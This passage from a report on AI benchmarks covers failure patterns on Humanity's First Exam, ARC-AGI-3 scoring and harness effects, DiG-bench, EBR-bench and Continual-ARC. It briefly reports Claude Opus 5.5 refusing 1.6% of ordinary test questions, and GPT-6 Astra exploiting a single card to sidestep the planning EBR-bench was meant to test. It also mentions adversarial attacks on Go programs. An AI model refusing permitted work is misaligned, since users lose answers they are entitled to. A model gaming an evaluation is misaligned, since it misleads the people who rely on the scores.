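An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, and a second AI judge broadly confirmed its labels. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many of the wrong answers were nearly right, for example off by one.

More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its all-16 score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but thinking longer helps little if the model has misread an image. Tools for enlarging or measuring parts of an image might help more, but the test did not allow them.

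People and models had difficulty with different skills. Across the original 315 seeds, people were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). On the final seeds, the 18 models averaged 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical and rule-following ones. The two sets of questions differ, so only the order of the skills can be compared. Even on the visual seeds that all four people had solved, the models averaged 81% on one try. The leading models did much better than this average on visual tasks, so the result applies more to AI models in general than to the best ones.

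In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the crucial detail. One would expect such errors if training on common puzzles sometimes leads a model to answer the version it has seen before instead of the one it was given.

Small changes to a question could greatly affect whether models answered it correctly. When the 12 best models failed any question in a family, they usually failed only one, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, while the other three questions had very few failures. The researchers had checked that variant for ambiguity, so models from different developers may share weaknesses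 that are hard to predict from their performance on similar questions.

Some failures were refusals rather than mistakes in seeing or reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its all-16 score by 4.4 points. A user who needs an answer would still count refusals as failures, but better vision would not fix them.

### Average error and repeated failures

*Humanity's First Exam* also includes scores for some older models, which can be used to check whether a model's repeated failures fell as fast as its average error. The table shows failure rates in percent for models that were not used to select the questions, with the share of failures removed in brackets, calculated from the published scores.

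| Change of model | Wrong on one try | Wrong on all four tries | At least one failure in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.8 → 2.7 (79%) | 8.5 → 1.6 (81%) | 45.8 → 13.1 (71%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-6.1 Terra | 18.4 → 5.3 (71%) | 11.2 → 3.4 (70%) | 61.0 → 23.6 (61%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 14.3 → 6.6 (54%) | 10.1 → 4.7 (53%) | 50.3 → 26.3 (48%) |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 18.7 → 8.8 (53%) | 14.2 → 5.8 (59%) | 52.7 → 37.0 (30%) |

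Repeated failures fell about as fast as average error in all four comparisons. The share of families with at least one failure fell more slowly, partly because when a model fails several of the 16 attempts in a family, a newer version has to fix all of them before the family counts as solved.

The table may overstate progress because some of the older models are closely related to those used to select the questions. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were on the selection panel, and their immediate successors may share some of their weaknesses. Li found with MMLU-Pro that this kind of selection can put a whole family of models at a disadvantage.

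The pattern may be different among the best models. The error rate on a single try fell from 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the rate of failing all four tries stayed at about 2%. The newer model was more consistent on questions its predecessor sometimes solved, but did not clearly solve more of the questions its predecessor failed every time. These differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers also cite work on agents in which consistency between runs and robustness to small changes in a task improved more slowly than accuracy.

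These results don't show what happened to very rare failures. A question entered the test because a model failed it at least once in a few attempts. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 requests would almost never meet that condition, so it could persist while every score in the table improved.

### Old failures and new searches

Scores on visual and spatial tasks rose quickly between model versions. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the all-16 score rose from 30.5% to 62.4% on visual tasks and from 33.4% to 74.3% on spatial ones. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the visual score rose from 73.9% to 90.2%. Vision is still the largest source of errors in the test. Newer models also did much better on the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but that improvement is harder to interpret because the questions are public.

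The weakness in Go programs lasted longer, but the comparison is uneven because researchers kept training new attackers. If they had tested each new version of KataGo only against the original attacker, they would have concluded that the problem was solved in 2023. The scores on both exams resemble tests against the original attacker, because newer models faced questions selected to defeat older ones.

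Language models may not have a weakness as persistent as the ring attack. Finding out would take a fresh search against each new model. Google has taken a first step by offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The competition will almost certainly produce new failures, but to show whether models are becoming harder to defeat, the organisers would also need to count unsuccessful attempts and repeat the search on later models.

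## Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench

ARC Prize designs each new benchmark around a kind of task that people can do and AI can't yet, rather than collecting single questions that models get wrong. Its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games that people or models must play without being told what the controls do, what the rules are or how to win.

In one of the games, the player moves a symbol around a maze with a limited supply of energy. Some markers rotate the symbol or change its colour, and the level ends when the symbol reaches a target it matches. The player has to discover this by moving around and watching what changes.

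ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to keep other skills out of the test. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each has at least six levels, which start easy and later combine several mechanics. The designers treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both could be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

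About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. It therefore calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish every game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

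ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a contest. Testing commercial models means sending the semi-private games to the developers' servers. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize made them different because it believed models had done well on its earlier private puzzles by training on many similar puzzles.

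### How the scoring works

A model earns points for completing levels in few moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule, in which h is the number of moves a typical person needed and a is the number the model needed:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the person needed 10 moves and the model needed 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Thinking or running code between moves does not lower the score.

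A game's score is a weighted average in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. Unfinished levels score zero. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so a model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as a person, scores 6/21, or 29%. A model that completes all six but needs twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. A middling score can therefore mean either that a model completed only part of a game or that it completed the whole game inefficiently.

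The typical person here is the median player among those who completed the level, so a score of 100% is better than average human performance. OpenAI estimates that ARC Prize's average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of truncating them.

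| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1 |
| November | GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | Not stated | 100.0 |

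The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't list the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter, not its score with the standard harness, so the November scores probably come from the adapter too. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is the highest score in the table that is labelled as standard-harness.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores came from different harnesses.

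The standard harness also changed during the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5% for that model and a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so their scores may be slightly too low by comparison.

### What a model remembers between moves

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations.

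ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings kept comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize decided to report scores both with the standard setup and with provider-specific settings. In its tests on the semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
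|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. At the lowest reasoning setting there should be no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points, so much of the adapter's benefit probably comes from a better record of earlier moves. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. It may have reasoned in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

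The harness explains only part of the rise. With its memory preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games in a similar harness. Astra, the newer model, was much better with either kind of memory.

### From wrong theories to working models

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their runs. The models often noticed what a move did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated the maze game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

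Winning a level could reinforce a mistake. Opus completed the first level of another game while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. It then relied on this theory in the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, and never recovered. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) argues more generally that success can leave several competing explanations open.

By July, Claude Opus 5 was translating games into algebraic notation and working out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It solved five games that no earlier model had solved. GPT-6 Astra's notes were even more compact and precise than Opus 5's.

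In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models mostly either failed to understand a game or played it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won.

In PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code, Astra built its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no code or scratch pad, so they and Astra were not tested on equal terms.

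### Hidden games and practice on similar ones

The best standard-harness score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, even though ARC Prize kept the test games hidden and made them unlike the public ones. Memorised solutions can hardly explain this rise, so people who think gains are broad can cite it as evidence.

But developers could have trained their models on similar games. Games suit reinforcement learning because software can detect a win automatically, and developers can have a model write many new ones. ARC Prize warns against this kind of preparation in its technical report, but it can't inspect developers' training data.

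Some models that did well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles did very badly on the games.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 78.1 | 5.8 | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.6 | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | Standard |

One explanation is that the developers of the first two models had trained them on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which came out a year before ARC-AGI-3, but not on games. However, the games also require exploring and keeping track of many moves, and smaller models may be worse at both. Sonnet may also have had the more helpful harness. The scores show that skill at the puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to the games, but they don't show why some models succeeded at both.

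Results on the public games are harder to interpret because models may have seen those games in training. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness built on Codex, completed every public level and scored about 99%. The model was released after the games, and Rodionov treats the result as evidence about the public set only.

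### Reading the grid

The games may also have tested visual perception more than their designers intended. The standard harness gives a model each screen as 4,096 numbers, and the model has to work out which of them form a wall or an object.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the maze game in several forms. Given only the grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. It finished in 12 to 24 moves with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of the layout, and 6 when it could also write code. A person needs about 10. Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between failing and finishing is large.

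In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took. In March, the same model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games in the standard harness.

Some of the rise in scores during 2026 may come from better perception rather than better learning. ARC Prize had concluded that reading the grid was not the limiting factor, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game in the standard harness but 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. However, the Duke harness let the model analyse the screen with Python, which may have helped it see the board as well as plan its moves.

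### Text games with hidden rules

DiG-bench avoids the problem of perception by presenting its 70 games as short strings of text. The player types single characters and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, the rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a practice mode for experiments, and the scoring doesn't penalise extra steps. At least one person won each game on their first attempt, though most of the human players were people who enjoy puzzles.

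In a basic harness that preserved models' reasoning where possible, Claude Opus 5 won 50 games and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Gemini won 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules but no strategy, so its main difficulty was evidently finding the rules rather than following them. Opus 5 scored much higher than Gemini when neither was told the rules, which is good evidence that some newer models are better at discovering rules, not just at reading ARC-AGI-3's grids. However, most models played each game only once.

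More elaborate harnesses did not help in the available comparisons on the 20 hardest games. Opus 5 did no better with Prime Agent than with the basic harness, although it had scored 95.5% with Prime Agent on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Prime Agent may help mainly with large grids and long histories, which are less of a problem in short text games.

### Harnesses that test a model's theory

A harness called *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did help on both benchmarks. The model writes a program that predicts the screen after any move. The harness replays all the earlier moves and reports every wrong prediction so the model can correct the program. The model then uses the program to search for a series of moves that should reach its goal. The harness carries these out one at a time and stops as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

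Three models that predate GPT-6 scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness, 45.4% to 62.3% in ordinary coding harnesses, and 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of the 21 public DiG-bench games in the basic harness and 19 in Schema.

Stopping after a wrong prediction was especially valuable. On the ten hardest public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 52.4% without this step. In one level of the maze game, the version without it treated refuelling stations as reusable, continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

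These gains fit the view that models can learn a great deal during a task, since nobody retrained the models and the harness contained no solutions to the games. But the harness supplied a method of inquiry that the models did not reliably follow on their own, so the gains don't show how well a model would learn without it.

Stronger models seem to need less of this help. Rodionov compared four versions of a coding agent on the public games, from one that kept its theory of the game as text to one that had to write and verify a program. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, or giving either model more time to reason, often mattered more than which version of the agent was used. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the agent that kept its theory as text completed every level, using 41% fewer moves than people.

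### Open models in the Kaggle contest

The ARC Prize 2026 contest on the data-science site Kaggle tests what small open models can do. Entries run for at most nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access, on games the entrants have never seen. ARC Prize (2026) reports that The Duck, a harness in which an open model plays by writing and running Python, won a June milestone. It scored 1.21% on the hidden games, according to Banwait.

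Banwait's own harness, Sarbloh, later reached 16.53%. It turns each screen into a list of objects and relations, and it marks any guess about what an object does as something to test. It also uses a newer model than The Duck, so the harness may not explain all of the improvement.

On the public games, Sarbloh scored 72.5% when Banwait took its best result for each game over several runs, and 59.4% in a single pass. Both scores clearly overstated how well it would do in the contest, where it scored much lower. The gap doesn't prove that the system was tuned to the public games, because the hidden ones are harder and nine hours is a tight limit.

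### Practising one board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model improves when it plays the same game again, which an ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure and uses mostly cards, so memorised strategies and weak vision shouldn't affect the results much. Each playthrough covers five days of game time and has 21 possible objectives.

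In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the game 10 or 30 times in a simple harness, with the rulebook and a folder for notes. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but they started out better and did not learn faster.

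The models repeatedly made the tactical mistake of taking too much fatigue. Obstacles and animals cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and can play 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and played fewer than 8 rounds a day. They also tried few kinds of deck, although most of their playthroughs were for practice. With a strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though Epoch AI later found a larger effect with a more detailed guide. Epoch AI concluded in July that AI systems remained "fairly limited by their training distributions".

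Epoch AI then introduced a better measure of learning:

learning score = best of two scored games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

The same model plays under both conditions, so knowledge it had from the start can't explain the difference. The models available in July had learning scores around zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes.

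Test settings still affect scores about as much as practice does. When Epoch AI condensed GPT-5.5's conversation earlier, its score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, but the same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. An outside audit also found that the original setup limited models' performance, so the flat results in July may have understated what those models could learn.

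Performance jumped with GPT-6 Astra. It achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's author page for Benjamin Ou. The best of the people Epoch AI tested had used the same card. Astra learned something about an unfamiliar game by finding the card, but using it let Astra avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was meant to test. Epoch AI has since banned the card. Leading models now typically score above the median of the 13 people who completed its study.

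### Getting better at games in general

A model can learn one game well without getting better at learning new ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave models a long series of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the same rules returned later with new grids. The models could keep notes and programs between puzzles. The study then tested them on rules they had never seen.

A model paid for each wrong answer and each example it requested. If U₀ is the average cost without anything saved from earlier puzzles and U is the cost with it, the share saved is

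S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

A model whose average cost fell from 50 to 40 would have a share of 0.2. On new rules, GLM-5.3 Flash's own notes did not reduce its cost. With expert instructions on what to store, its share was 0.07, which could be chance, although the same instructions helped it reach 0.74 on rules it had already met. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a share of 0.29 on new rules after the researchers changed its parameters by training it to imitate GLM.

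Notes therefore helped a model remember particular rules, while training improved its general ability to find them. The experiment used fairly weak models, and Qwen had a stronger teacher, so better models may learn more from their notes. But if a company lets an agent keep notes on its software, the agent may not learn the next program faster.

### What new games could settle

The best models now score near 100% on the existing ARC-AGI-3 games, so these games can no longer distinguish between them. Newly written games could show whether those models had practised on games similar to those in the test. Lenton and colleagues have begun this work with an ARC-AGI-3 version of their test, in which programs generate new instances of each task, but its results are still preliminary.

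A stronger test would use games that independent designers write after a model's release. Some could resemble ARC-AGI-3, while others could involve chance, delayed effects or opponents that adapt. If people found both kinds equally hard but a model did well only on the first, it would probably owe its success to practice on similar games. Testers could also give older and newer models the rules of each game, as Battleday's team did with Gemini. If the newer model's lead disappeared once both knew the rules, its advantage would be in working them out.

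ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It is exploring how future benchmarks could measure open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Such a benchmark would be hard for models at first, but if scores later rose, it would again be unclear how much of the gain came from training on similar tasks.
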